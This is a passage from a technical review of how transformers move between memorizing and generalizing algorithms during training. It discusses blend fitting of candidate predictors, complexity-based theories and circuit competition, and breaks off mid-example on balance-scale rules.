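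It is also unclear whether Wurgaft and colleagues' models were above the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' sense. Wurgaft and colleagues treat 256 and 512 tasks as past the threshold because the models were still generalizing after 100,000 steps. Raventós and colleagues would have trained the models on more data and checked whether the models moved toward ridge or away from it. If the models moved away, 256 and 512 tasks would be below the threshold, and Raventós and colleagues would also expect the models to memorize eventually.

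Generalization that looks stable after 100,000 steps can still be temporary. Wurgaft and colleagues tried to bring about memorization in their urn problem with longer runs, training for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512 while gradually lowering the learning rate. The time the relative distance took to pass 0.5 grew more than proportionally with the number of urns, and the last two crossings they observed came even later than their theory predicted.

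The results of these runs also depended on the training procedure. In a regression experiment where the learning rate rose and then fell, the model moved toward memorization as predicted when the rise took the first 500 steps, but the effect was much weaker when it took 5,000. With a constant rate, some models stopped partway. A run that levels off might have reached a lasting limit, or its learning rate might be unsuitable for going further.

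The experiments by Carroll and colleagues contain another hint of drift, among the models with 362 or more tasks, which they describe as going to ridge and staying there. With 362, 512 and 724 tasks, the loss on new tasks was lowest between steps 28,300 and 39,900, long before training ended. With 1,024 or more, it was lowest in the last 12,000 steps. A slight move toward memorization in the models with 362 to 724 tasks would produce this pattern. The learning rate, which rose until step 50,000, might also produce it, although it should have affected the models with more tasks as well. Either way, the models with 362 to 724 tasks had more than 100,000 further steps in which to memorize and made little progress, so a shortage of training is not a convincing explanation for the boundary.

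### Estimating a permanent boundary

Gibson and colleagues propose that models trained on few enough chains only delay memorization, while models trained on enough chains never memorize. They measured how long each model matched 2-Gen before its training loss fell below that of 2-Gen, which they say requires memorization. This interval grew steeply with the number of chains, K, and the best-fitting curve was proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², plus an offset.

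Ignoring the offset, going from 1,000 to 4,000 chains multiplies the interval by four, and going from 4,000 to 6,000 multiplies it by nine. At 7,000 chains the formula gives an infinite interval, so Gibson and colleagues take this as the number above which 2-Gen lasts indefinitely.

They checked the estimate by counting the individual chains each model had memorized and projecting that count to the end of learning. Above about 256 training chains, the share memorized fell in a straight line as the number of chains grew. If extended, the line reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. They regard the two estimates as consistent, though the estimates imply different outcomes for a model trained on 6,000 chains.

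Both figures are extrapolations. The interval can be measured only in models that started to memorize, so every point on the fitted curve comes from below the supposed boundary. A curve that rises steeply but never becomes infinite could look much the same over that range. Gibson and colleagues say that the boundary is hard to detect because the training loss keeps falling slowly, and that the network may eventually memorize if it trains long enough. They also propose a cause, a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve, which makes their case stronger than the curve alone would.

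Partial memorization also complicates the question of whether generalization lasts. With between about 256 and 5,000 chains, the model is projected to memorize only some of them. It would then have a lower training loss than 2-Gen, and so would count as memorizing, even though it would never fully match 2-Mem.

The theory of Wurgaft and colleagues also allows for lasting generalization. It predicts that the crossover takes longer as the two predictors' outputs become more alike, and they note that with enough tasks the time could approach infinity. Generalization then lasts because memorizing has almost no advantage left in training loss. Gibson and colleagues instead attribute lasting generalization to limited capacity, since memorizing would still lower the training loss but the network can't store enough to do it. The physicist Gautam Reddy is an author of both papers.

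No finite run can prove that a model will never memorize, but one could refute the estimated boundary of 7,000 chains. If the same transformer, trained on 10,000 chains, eventually had a clearly lower training loss than 2-Gen, the boundary would be higher than that, if it exists at all. The test would need a learning rate that stays large enough for the model to keep changing. It would also need several random seeds, because near the lower boundary the seed alone could determine which algorithm a model followed.

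## Models that match a blend of candidates

Park and colleagues look for the weighted average of their four Markov-chain candidates that comes closest to the model's predictions. They call this linear interpolation of algorithms, and each candidate's share of the average is its mixture weight. When a model is partway through a slow change of algorithm, the weights show how far the change has gone, which naming the nearest candidate would not.

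### Fitting the weights

Write h for the model's probabilities for the next symbol. The method looks for the four weights that minimize the average of

[h − (w₁ × 1-Mem + w₂ × 2-Mem + w₃ × 1-Gen + w₄ × 2-Gen)]²

where no weight is negative and the four add up to one. The fit for a single checkpoint has four steps:

1. Draw sequences from the training chains. Park and colleagues used 300 independent draws.

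2. Record the ten probabilities that the checkpoint gives after each sequence, and compute the ten that each candidate gives.

3. Average the candidates using some trial weights, and measure the squared difference between this blend and the model.

4. Adjust the weights until the average squared difference is as small as possible.

Requiring nonnegative weights stops one candidate from canceling out another. Without this constraint, weights of 3 and −2 might fit well but would make no sense as shares. Park and colleagues chose squared error because KL divergence was numerically less convenient and gave similar results whenever the fit succeeded.

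With only two candidates, M and G, the best weight on M has a formula:

w = Σ (h − G)(M − G) ÷ Σ (M − G)², summed over the test inputs

If the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the nearer end of the range is the best allowed weight.

In the earlier two-symbol example, 2-Mem gives B a probability of 0.90 after A B A B A B A and 0.11 after A A B B B A A, while 2-Gen gives 0.80 and 0.40. Suppose a model gives 0.83 and 0.31. The weight on 2-Mem is then 0.0291/0.0941, or 0.31, and the blend matches the model on both sequences to two decimal places. Because the candidates disagree more on the second sequence, it supplies 89% of the denominator and largely determines the weight.

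### How well the blends fit

The blends fitted the model's behavior closely across training steps and numbers of chains. The remaining squared error was around 0.001 in most conditions and rose to about 0.005 at the boundaries between phases. For comparison, predicting 0.1 for each of the ten symbols would give a squared error of about 0.08 against a random chain's true probabilities, summed over the symbols.

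To check whether the method would find phases with any four candidates, Park and colleagues also replaced theirs with four arbitrary ones, such as a fixed random table and a rule that always predicts the same symbol. The weights then stayed mostly constant throughout training. When they fitted all eight candidates together, the arbitrary ones got almost no weight and the original four showed the same phases as before. This test is fairly easy to pass, since none of the arbitrary candidates was a sensible way to do the task.

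The weights on the candidates can show changes that are hard to see in the training loss. In the run with 128 chains where 1-Mem lasted a long time, the error on training chains fell smoothly while the weight moved to other candidates. When 2-Gen appeared, the error changed only slightly on training chains but much more on new chains.

### From seen chains to unseen ones

Park and colleagues then used the weights fitted on training chains to predict how the model would do on new chains. They computed the candidates' outputs on sequences from the new chains and averaged them using these weights. The error of this blend followed the model's error as it fell and rose during training.

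The test on new chains is the strongest evidence for the blends. The researchers fitted three numbers at every checkpoint to match the model as closely as possible on training chains, then kept those numbers unchanged for the new chains. 2-Gen predicts new chains well and 2-Mem predicts them badly, so a blend with the wrong weights would have had a clearly different error from the model's. Training also put no direct pressure on the model to act like the blend on chains it never saw. However, the test compares only the sizes of the errors, not the outputs themselves. Wurgaft and colleagues, who blend two candidates, have modeled only sequences from training tasks and list new tasks as a next step.

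The model always did slightly better on new chains than its blend predicted. Park and colleagues suggest that 2-Mem develops on top of 2-Gen and that some part of the network activates 2-Mem more readily for familiar chains. If so, the blend's weights depend on the input, and using a single set for each checkpoint is only an approximation.

### What a weight of one half means

If a fitted blend gives two candidates a weight of one half each, the model may be averaging their predictions on every input. It may also be using one candidate on half the inputs and the other on the rest, or running a third algorithm whose outputs lie between theirs.

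Suppose that on every test input M gives red a probability of 0.9 and G gives it 0.1. M is right about half of the inputs, and G is right about the other half. Three models could then look alike on average:

| Model | Output | Average output | Fitted weight on M | Squared distance from the blend | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages on every input | always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
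| Switches at random | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| Switches to the right candidate | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

All three rows have the same average output and fitted weight, but their outputs on single inputs differ, because a switching model is always 0.4 away from the blend. A researcher can therefore distinguish averaging from switching by computing (h − G)/(M − G) for each input and plotting the results. The values are all near 0.5 if the model averages the candidates, and near 0 or 1 if it switches between them.

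On this plot, a third algorithm that always outputs 0.5 would look the same as a blend. Inputs on which M gives 0.9 and G gives 0.5 would distinguish the two, because averaging gives 0.7 there and the third algorithm still gives 0.5. An error between those of two candidates is even weaker evidence of a blend, because many algorithms could produce it. Park and colleagues found such errors when they gave Llama-3.1 language models digit sequences from a Markov chain without saying what the sequences were. The models' errors fell between those of 1-Gen and 2-Gen.

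A more realistic third algorithm is a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers both training tasks and new ones. In the earlier example, it could give half of its prior to the two training urns, which are 80% and 30% red, and spread the other half evenly over urns of every proportion. Ten blues in a row have a probability of 0.014 under the training urns and 0.091 under the wider prior, so the memorizing predictor gets a weight of only 0.13. Eight reds and two blues, in a given order, have probabilities of 0.0034 and 0.0020, so its weight is 0.63. The Bayesian predictor averages the two predictions on every input, but the weights change with the sequence, which a fit with one weight for all inputs would miss.

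Wurgaft and colleagues treat the blend as a literal average, with weights that depend on the numbers of training steps and tasks but not on the sequence. The small errors that Park and colleagues report seem to support this, but a rough calculation shows that they don't rule out a model that switches between the candidates. The test sequences were usually 400 symbols long, so the current symbol would have appeared about 40 times. After 40 appearances, 2-Gen still misses a chain's true probabilities by about 0.016 in summed squared error, while 2-Mem has identified the training chain and is almost exactly right. A model that used each of them half the time would differ from the best blend by a quarter of that, or 0.004, which is no more than the error at the phase boundaries, where a weight near one half is most likely.

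### Evidence that the weights depend on the input

Results on the new chains rule out two simple kinds of switching. The models got worse at new chains, which would not happen if they used 2-Mem for every familiar chain and 2-Gen for every new one. Their error was also slightly lower than the blend's, whereas switching at random would make it higher, as in the table. A modest shift toward 2-Gen on unfamiliar chains fits both results.

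The blend also changes with sequence length. Park and colleagues describe models trained on 32 chains that mostly follow 2-Mem on short sequences and mix in 1-Gen by an amount that depends on length. The models' error rises, then falls, as the sequence gets longer. In other conditions, a model mostly follows 1-Mem on short sequences and 2-Gen on long ones. Blend weights fitted on sequences of 400 symbols therefore don't reliably predict how the same checkpoint behaves on sequences of 20.

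The weights may differ between training chains too, because a model can memorize some chains and not others. An overall weight of one half on 2-Mem could then mean that the model has fully memorized half the chains. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorized if the model's loss on it was more than 0.001 below 2-Gen's. That cutoff is about the size of the chance variation they saw in models trained on unlimited chains. This count can't confirm that half the chains are fully memorized, because a chain the model has only slightly memorized also passes the cutoff. The distribution of losses across individual chains would show whether the chains fall into two groups.

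Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, studied problems where the best candidate depends on the input. Each input had 32 examples, and there were four candidates:

- ridge regression, for problems in which every coefficient matters;
- lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, for problems in which only two to four of the 24 matter;
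- Huber regression, which limits the influence of outliers, for very noisy data;
- nearest neighbors, which copies the answers of similar examples, for rules that vary from region to region.

They trained transformers with 44 million to 612 million parameters on a mixture of these problems, without labeling each problem's kind. They also proved that if each of two candidates is right on half the problems and off by Δ on the others, any fixed blend of the two has an average squared error at least Δ²/4 higher than that of perfect switching. With predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, Δ is 0.8, which gives the 0.16 in the table.

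Their errors on test problems, scaled so that different problems are comparable, were:

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Best single candidate | 0.239 |
| Transformer, 44 million weights | 0.234 |
| Blend with fixed weights | 0.219 |
| Blend with weights that depend on the input | 0.184 |
| Learned selector that picks one candidate per input | 0.176 |
| Transformer, 306 million weights | 0.167 |

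The larger transformer did much better than the fixed blend, so if the blend's weights were close to the best possible, this transformer can't be a fixed blend of these four candidates. The smallest transformer did worse than the fixed blend, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Small differences in the table are not very reliable, because some of the reported figures conflict. A perfect selector should have exactly the error of the candidate it selects, but for problems in which every coefficient matters, Zhang and Ma report an error of 0.180 for the selector and 0.149 for ridge.

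The larger transformer might still be averaging the candidates with weights that change from input to input, or using an algorithm that isn't among them. As Zhang and Ma made the problems sparser, the behavior of their 167-million-parameter model moved smoothly toward lasso. Averaging would produce this smooth curve, but so would switching abruptly between algorithms on each input if the model sometimes misjudged how sparse the problem was. Zhang and Ma do not claim to have found a discrete switch, and they limit their conclusions to models trained on their own benchmark.

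### When the weights are undetermined

Like relative distance, mixture weights mean little if the candidates nearly agree on the test inputs. With two candidates, moving the weight away from its best value w* raises the average squared error by

(w − w*)² × average of (M − G)²

If M and G differ by 0.01 on every input, switching from all G to all M adds only 0.0001 to the error. That is a tenth of the error that typically remained in Park and colleagues' fits, so any weight would fit about equally well. If two candidates agree exactly, the data determine only the sum of their weights.

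Park and colleagues found this overlap with a fifth candidate, which weighs the training chains as 1-Mem does but predicts from their long-run symbol frequencies instead of their tables. With many training chains, it got a small weight that overlapped with 1-Gen's, and they dropped it. Leaving out a candidate makes the remaining weights look more certain, but the model may still be using the omitted rule.

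Candidates can also be redundant even when no two of them agree. If three candidates always give 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, a model that outputs 0.5 could have all its weight on the last one, half on each of the others, or any mix of those two blends. Comparing the candidates in pairs would not reveal this, but checking whether any candidate matches a blend of the others on the test inputs would.

The remedy is to add inputs on which the candidates and their blends make different predictions. Long sequences from new chains separate 2-Mem from 2-Gen well, because 2-Mem ends up predicting from a single stored chain. With ten symbols, even the stored chain nearest to the true one is usually farther from it than the plain average of all the stored chains. Park and colleagues also tested the repeating pattern 0, 1, 2, which a random chain would almost never produce. A checkpoint in the 2-Gen phase continued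 it correctly every time. After the model's behavior shifted to 2-Mem, it followed a similar training chain instead, and its accuracy fell to one third.

The way researchers select such inputs can bias the evidence against averaging. Zhang and Ma labeled each input with the candidate nearest to the model's output, and scored how well the labels matched the kind of problem. The score was 94.8 out of 100 for the quarter of inputs with the clearest labels, and 66.3 for the quarter with the least clear. But they measured clarity by how much closer the model's output was to the nearest candidate than to the second nearest. A model that averages two candidates equally is the same distance from both, so keeping only the clear cases removes the best evidence of averaging. Selecting inputs by the distance between the candidates avoids this bias because it doesn't depend on the model's output.

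## Why one algorithm gives way to another

Distances and mixture weights show when a model moves from one candidate algorithm to another, but not why. The end of transient generalization is easy to explain, because memorizing lowers the training loss. It is harder to explain why the model first comes close to the generalizing predictor, since the memorizing predictor has a lower training loss throughout. Perhaps the generalizing predictor is simpler, the network can learn it sooner, or the two predictors share parts.

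### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. The approach comes from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behavior as the best response to an environment, given the learner's limits. Each predictor has a prior probability, and the training data update it. The log-odds of the memorizing predictor M against the generalizing predictor G are

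η = log [p(data | M) ÷ p(data | G)] + log [p(M) ÷ p(G)]

The first term is the evidence. For an ideal learner, each training sequence would add the difference between G's loss and M's loss on that sequence, so N sequences would add N × ΔL, where ΔL is the average difference.

Neural networks learn less than this from each example. To account for that, Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss approaches its final value as a power law, with an excess of A/n^α after n steps. The sum of this excess over N steps is proportional to N^(1−α), which they use in place of N. The evidence becomes γN^(1−α)ΔL, where γ is a constant. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much training provides only ten times the evidence.

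The second term is the prior, which favors simple predictors. K, the Kolmogorov complexity of a predictor, is the length in bits of the shortest program that carries it out. The prior probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power −K^β, and β adjusts how strongly complexity counts. Combining the terms gives

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The predicted weight on M is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and G gets the rest. Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and most of the weight is on G. The evidence for M keeps growing while the penalty stays fixed. The switch comes when η is zero:

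N* = [log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) ÷ (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose α is 0.5, the complexity term is 20 and γΔL is 0.1. The switch comes at step 200², or 40,000. The weight on M is 0.06 at step 30,000 and 0.91 at step 50,000, so most of the change happens in a fairly short part of the run. More tasks delay the switch because a longer list is more complex and because the two predictors' losses are closer together. If the complexity term rises to 30 and γΔL falls to 0.075, the switch comes at step 160,000.

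The derivation is loose in one step, where Wurgaft and colleagues treat γ as a constant. The formula for γ includes the predictor's own loss, which differs between M and G and changes with the number of tasks.

### Complexity as compressed size

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but compressing a predictor gives an upper bound. Wurgaft and colleagues bundled the Python code for each predictor with any data it needs, removed comments and unnecessary spaces, compressed the bundle with four standard programs and kept the smallest result. In the urn setting, the generalizing predictor is a few lines of code regardless of the number of urns. The memorizing predictor also needs a table of every training urn, so its bundle grows with the number of urns.

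The exponent β greatly weakens the penalty on complexity. A table of 256 urns with eight colors contains 2,048 numbers, or about 65,000 bits if each number takes 32 bits and the table hardly compresses. Without the exponent, the prior odds against memorizing would be around 2^65,000 to 1. With β at 0.5, they would be around 2^256 to 1. When the researchers removed β from the formula, the penalty was much too severe to match their transformers' behavior.

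The fitted β fell as the researchers widened the part of the network that processes each position separately. They suggest that larger models penalize complexity less, which would explain why their wider models memorized more. But they fitted β to those same models, so the lower β describes the extra memorization more than it explains it.

### How well the formula fits

For each map of training steps against numbers of tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues chose α, β and γ so that the predicted blend of M and G came as close as possible to the transformer's outputs. They fitted the three numbers on 80% of the conditions in the grid and kept the other 20% for checking. Fitting a separate weight at every checkpoint, as Park and colleagues did, would have taken more than 900 numbers for many of the maps. The results across 72 maps were:

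| Problem | Match to the transformer's outputs | Correlation between predicted weight on M and relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last column is more informative. M and G give similar predictions on many inputs from training tasks, so even a blend with the wrong weights could match the transformer's outputs well. But a blend can track relative distance, which the researchers did not use in the fit, only if its weights are right.

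The formula describes the 11 training runs in each map with only three fitted numbers, but a good fit doesn't establish that the explanation behind it is correct. The researchers fitted the numbers to outputs of the same models they were explaining, and the held-out conditions came from the same grids. Any smooth formula in which memorization increases with training and decreases with the number of tasks would reproduce the broad pattern. Comparing the formula with a generic curve that also has three adjustable numbers would show how much the loss and complexity terms contribute.

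The formula correctly predicted switching times except in the longest urn runs, and such predictions are harder to get right by accident. Setting α to zero, which assumes the network learns from examples as efficiently as an ideal learner, made the formula predict memorization much too early.

The formula also covers only two candidates. Wurgaft and colleagues think extending it to the four Markov-chain predictors would be straightforward, but they have not done so.

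The complexity measure failed in one group of classification problems, where each item had 16 numbers. With few items to memorize, the two predictors had nearly the same loss and compressed to about the same size, so the formula gave neither a clear advantage, but the transformers closely matched the memorizing predictor. To improve the fit, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in these three conditions only, but the formula still put too little weight on memorizing in some cases.

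They infer that storing a few items is much simpler for a transformer than finding and copying a matching item, even though both take only a short Python program. This is a serious failure of the compression measure, because the losses did not distinguish the predictors here and the outcome depended on complexity, which the measure got wrong.

### The local learning coefficient

Carroll and colleagues also attribute the switch to a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but they measure complexity in the network itself. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks.

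The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how precisely a network's weights have to be set to keep the loss low. Around a solution, there is a region of weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. With one weight w and a loss of w², the region extends √ε on each side, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the region is wider and λ is only 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. The coefficient is therefore a count of effective parameters, in which an ordinary parameter counts as one half.

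Watanabe's formula gives the cost of a solution u after n training samples as approximately

n × loss(u) + λ(u) × log n

A Bayesian learner puts more probability on the neighborhood of a solution when this quantity is lower. For an ordinary statistical model with k parameters, λ is k/2, and doubling the quantity gives the Bayesian information criterion, which Rubruck and colleagues used to classify people's strategies.

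Now let u be a set of weights that carries out ridge regression, and v a set that carries out dMMSE, the memorizing predictor. The log-odds of u against v are approximately

n × [loss(v) − loss(u)] + [λ(v) − λ(u)] × log n

If dMMSE has a lower loss than ridge but a higher coefficient λ, the complexity term makes ridge more probable at first. Since the number of samples n grows faster than log n, dMMSE eventually becomes more probable. The switch comes when n/log n exceeds the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss. With a gap of 20 in λ and 0.01 in loss, this happens after about 20,000 samples. Halving the loss gap delays it to about 43,000.

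In Carroll and colleagues' formula, the evidence grows in proportion to the data and the complexity penalty grows slowly. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the penalty is fixed and the evidence grows more slowly than the data. Halving the loss gap would roughly double the switching time under the first formula, but quadruple it under the second when α is 0.5. Experiments could test this difference, but Carroll and colleagues use their formula only to predict the order of events. Their formula describes Bayesian inference, and nobody has shown exactly how it carries over to a network trained in small steps.

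They expect three patterns, depending on the number of tasks. With few tasks, dMMSE should have both a lower loss and a lower coefficient than ridge, so the model should go straight to dMMSE. With an intermediate number, dMMSE should have a lower loss but a higher coefficient, which produces transient generalization. With many tasks, dMMSE's advantage in loss should be so small, and its coefficient so high, that the model stays near ridge throughout training. The compression measure missed a case like the first one in classification, where memorizing a few items was simpler for the network than generalizing.

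The coefficient belongs to a particular set of weights, so Carroll and colleagues couldn't measure it for the formulas themselves. They used finished transformers that matched each predictor. Starting from a model's final weights, they took many small random steps that favored low loss and stayed near the starting point. They then computed

estimated λ = nb × (average loss nearby − loss at the final weights)

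where b sets how strongly the steps favor low loss. The loss rises less when the surroundings are flat, which gives a lower estimate.

The models trained on many tasks had coefficients close to that of the model trained on unlimited tasks, which represents ridge. Among the models that matched dMMSE, the coefficient was below ridge's when there were few tasks and rose as the number of tasks increased. It crossed ridge's value at about the task diversity where transient generalization begins, as the theory predicts.

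Above 32 tasks, however, the coefficient for dMMSE stopped rising. This surprised the researchers, because a model has to store four times as much for 128 tasks as for 32. They suggest that these transformers may have only partly matched dMMSE. The models still turned toward dMMSE later as the number of tasks grew, so the measured complexity can't explain the growing delay over this range. The shrinking loss gap alone might explain it.

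The theory also implies that ridge should always give way eventually, but the models with 362 or more tasks showed no clear shift away from it. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion about why, but they list four possible reasons: too little training, limited capacity, a declining ability to learn, and a real difference between Bayesian inference and ordinary training.

### A race between circuits

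Gibson and colleagues argue that the lower boundary in their Markov-chain problem, at about 94 chains, depends on how quickly the network builds each solution, rather than on the loss or complexity of the finished solutions. Below the boundary, their transformer memorizes without reaching 2-Gen, the generalizing predictor that uses pairs of symbols. They explain this as a race between two circuits, each a set of connected parts that carries out one algorithm.

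Memorizing takes longer with more chains, but forming the 2-Gen circuit does not. Memorization is therefore faster when there are few chains, and the 2-Gen circuit forms faster when there are many.

To explain the timing of 2-Gen, the researchers analyzed a much simpler transformer trained on unlimited chains. The circuit needs a first layer that attends to the preceding symbol and a second layer that uses this information to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Neither layer helps much without the other, so the loss hardly changes at first. Learning starts from weak regularities in the data. For example, a random ten-symbol chain returns to its starting symbol after two steps about 10.8% of the time, rather than the 10% expected by chance, which slightly favors attention to the preceding symbol in the first layer. The loss drops suddenly once both layers are strong enough to help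 each other.

Gibson and colleagues tested this by redrawing the second-to-last symbol of each sequence, which removed the regularity. As their theory predicted, attention to the preceding symbol then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. Such regularities are typical of random chains, which may explain why the timing hardly depends on how many chains are in the training set.

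An early lead can decide the outcome if the network blends the two circuits' predictions:

output = θ × (circuit a's prediction) + (1 − θ) × (circuit b's prediction)

Suppose a model blends two circuits, a and b, where θ is a's share of the blend and 1 − θ is b's. At θ = 0.5, a gives the correct next symbol a probability of 0.2 and b gives it 0.1. Raising θ lowers the loss, so training raises it. The training signal that reaches each circuit is proportional to its share, so when θ reaches 0.9, the signal to b is scaled by only 0.1 and b improves slowly. If θ changes faster than the circuits do, a can prevail even if b would have had the lower loss once it was complete.

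The researchers changed the speed of each circuit separately. In one experiment, they cut the training signal for attention to the preceding symbol to a tenth of its normal strength, and trained for ten times as many steps to allow for the slower learning. This slowed 2-Gen but not the single-symbol memorizing circuit, which doesn't use that attention, and the boundary roughly doubled. In the other experiment, they gave part of the second layer the identity of the chain that had produced each sequence. This sped up memorization but left 2-Gen's timing unchanged when there were many chains, and the boundary rose about tenfold.

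Slowing 2-Gen is the more important test because it left the data, the architecture and the output for any given set of weights unchanged. Each candidate therefore had the same loss, compressed size and local learning coefficient as before. If those quantities alone determined which algorithm the network learned, the boundary should not have moved. The tenfold increase is weaker evidence against that explanation. A network that receives the chain's identity no longer has to infer it, which makes memorizing simpler and more accurate, so a tradeoff between loss and complexity would also predict a higher boundary.

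One possible defense of the tradeoff is that the prior describes what a particular training procedure tends to learn. The derivation by Wurgaft and colleagues allows the prior to depend on that procedure, so slowing 2-Gen could count as lowering its prior probability. But compressed size can't predict such a change, and fitting a new β would imply that slowing one circuit had somehow reduced the complexity penalty for the whole network. A separate adjustment for 2-Gen would work better, but it would resemble the factor of five needed to make the tradeoff fit the classification results.

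The other reply is more convincing. With 150 chains, for example, both networks would end up memorizing, but the unmodified network would pass through 2-Gen first, while the one with the slowed circuit would memorize directly. The intervention shows that the speed at which a circuit forms affects which algorithms the network passes through, but it doesn't contradict a theory about which algorithm the network follows in the end. Gibson and colleagues themselves say the network later moves from 2-Gen to memorization because memorization has lower loss.

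Wurgaft and colleagues add that models in their urn problem also generalize temporarily, even though these one-layer transformers never form the 2-Gen circuit. An explanation that depends on that circuit therefore can't cover every case, though other circuits might compete in a similar way.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the upper boundary to limited capacity rather than speed, which they tested in a small network that condenses each sequence into a vector and then turns the vector into predictions. The number of chains at which memorizing stopped being better than 2-Gen grew roughly exponentially with the vector's length, for vectors of up to about 100 numbers. Removing one layer from the part that turns the vector into predictions cut that number of chains tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that produces the vector had little effect. Recognizing a chain was therefore relatively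 easy for the network, and recovering its transition probabilities was the bottleneck.

### Strategies that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that a strategy can compete with another and also help it form, whereas in a race, one circuit's progress can only hold back the other. "Coopetition" is a game theory term for competitors who also cooperate.

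The researchers trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each input showed two labeled characters, then a third for the model to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. The model could copy the label of the matching character, which also works for new labels, or recall the label it had learned for that class. To tell which it was doing, they swapped the two labels in the input. A model that copies then gives the swapped label, while a model that recalls gives the one from training.

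The model copied early in training and recalled later. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it showed signs of both strategies. Unusually, its recall worked only when the correct label appeared somewhere in the input.

Both strategies use the second layer to select a label from the input and copy it to the output, but they use the first layer differently. For copying, the first layer attaches information about each character to the label that follows it, so the second layer can select a label whose character resembles the one being classified. For recall, each label mostly attends to itself in the first layer, and the second layer selects the label that belongs with the character's class.

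Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping layers between checkpoints. When they put the finished model's second layer into earlier checkpoints, the shift from copying to recall looked almost the same, except at the very start of training. When they instead used the first layer from a single checkpoint throughout, the model's behavior stopped changing.

They then assigned new labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work. A new network made little progress for a long time, although copying had appeared quickly in the original run. A network learned to copy rapidly when its second layer was taken from the end of the original run and held fixed. Copying was therefore easier to learn when recall was also possible, because training for recall helped build the part that both use.

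That second layer might have kept traces of the model's earlier copying. To rule this out, the researchers trained another model on data where only recall worked, and took second layers from its checkpoints. Layers taken after between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences enabled a new network to learn copying, but earlier and later ones did not. When the researchers moved whole models from the recall-only data to the original data, early checkpoints learned to copy for a while, but late ones never did.

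These results are hard to explain with either formula for loss and complexity, because in both, adding a second working strategy can only lower the probability of the first. One could measure a strategy's complexity given the parts the network already has, but its complexity would then depend on the order of training, so no single number would describe it.

Singh and colleagues capture the interaction in a small model that learns four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d. Copying needs a, b and c, while recall needs d, b and c. The loss is

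(error in copying + μ) × (error in recall) + α × (size of a)² × (size of d)²

Because the errors multiply, getting either strategy right reduces the loss. The constant μ makes perfect recall better than perfect copying, and the last term penalizes having both a (copying) and d (recall). The researchers gave d eight times as many numbers as a, which made recall slower to learn. In simulations, a was almost fully learned, then fell back to zero as d replaced it.

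If μ is zero, copying is as good as recall and lasts because it is faster. The researchers created this situation in the real task by making the matching character in the input identical to the query character, instead of another drawing from the same class. Copying then persisted in the two-layer transformer and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. The small model had led them to this successful intervention, but the formula by Wurgaft and colleagues gives the same prediction, because if recall no longer has a lower loss, ΔL is zero and evidence for switching never accumulates. The experiments with exchanged layers distinguish the two explanations.

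Shared parts may also matter for Markov chains. Gibson and colleagues found that 2-Gen and its memorizing counterpart, 2-Mem, both need a first layer that attends to the preceding symbol. A network that has learned 2-Gen may therefore already have part of 2-Mem. If so, a new network given the first layer of a 2-Gen checkpoint should reach 2-Mem sooner, which an experiment could test.

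## Strategies missing from the candidate list

The explanations in the previous section all concern algorithms that researchers had already written down. A model might follow an algorithm that nobody has thought of, and one of the listed candidates would still be the closest match.

A candidate set is closed if researchers assume it contains the algorithm the learner follows, and open if that algorithm may be missing. Researchers can accept the nearest candidate in a closed set, but in an open set they also have to check whether it matches the learner's behavior closely enough. If the right algorithm is missing, more data can make a wrong answer look more certain. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidates are that it lands heads 40% or 70% of the time. Fifty heads in 100 flips are about 790 times as likely under the first candidate as under the second. If the two started out equally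 probable, the first has a posterior of 99.9% after those flips, and more flips will push it closer to 100%.

Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World*, measured how often missing candidates lead to wrong matches in computer security, where analysts identify the software on a device from its replies to messages. They used 596 implementations of TLS, a protocol for secure connections. These implementations behave in 22 distinct ways, each represented by a reference model. When the researchers removed one model, a standard method still matched every implementation, but 4.5% of the implementations got the wrong match. With 11 models missing, 45.9% of the matches were wrong, and only 2.2% of the implementations matched nothing. That method can at least return "no match", whereas a search for the nearest candidate always returns a candidate.

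Allowing for mistakes makes a missing strategy harder to notice, because a higher lapse rate can account for answers that no listed strategy predicts. Balance-scale research from the 1970s and 1980s is a good example.

### New test items

Jansen and colleagues describe two procedures that Siegler's four rules leave out. A child using the addition rule adds the number of weights to their distance on each side and predicts that the side with the larger sum goes down. A child using the "buggy" rule imagines moving the larger pile outward one peg at a time, removing one weight with each move, until the two sides have equal weights or equal distances. Each move leaves the sum unchanged, so both procedures always give the same answer. Jansen and colleagues group them as the compensation rule, which was one of the most common rules from about age 11.

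Siegler sorted conflict problems by which side goes down, and that doesn't reliably reveal whether a child adds. The following problems show what a test needs:

| Left side | Right side | Rules I and II | Addition rule | Rule IV (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights at distance 2 | 2 weights at distance 4 | left | right | right |
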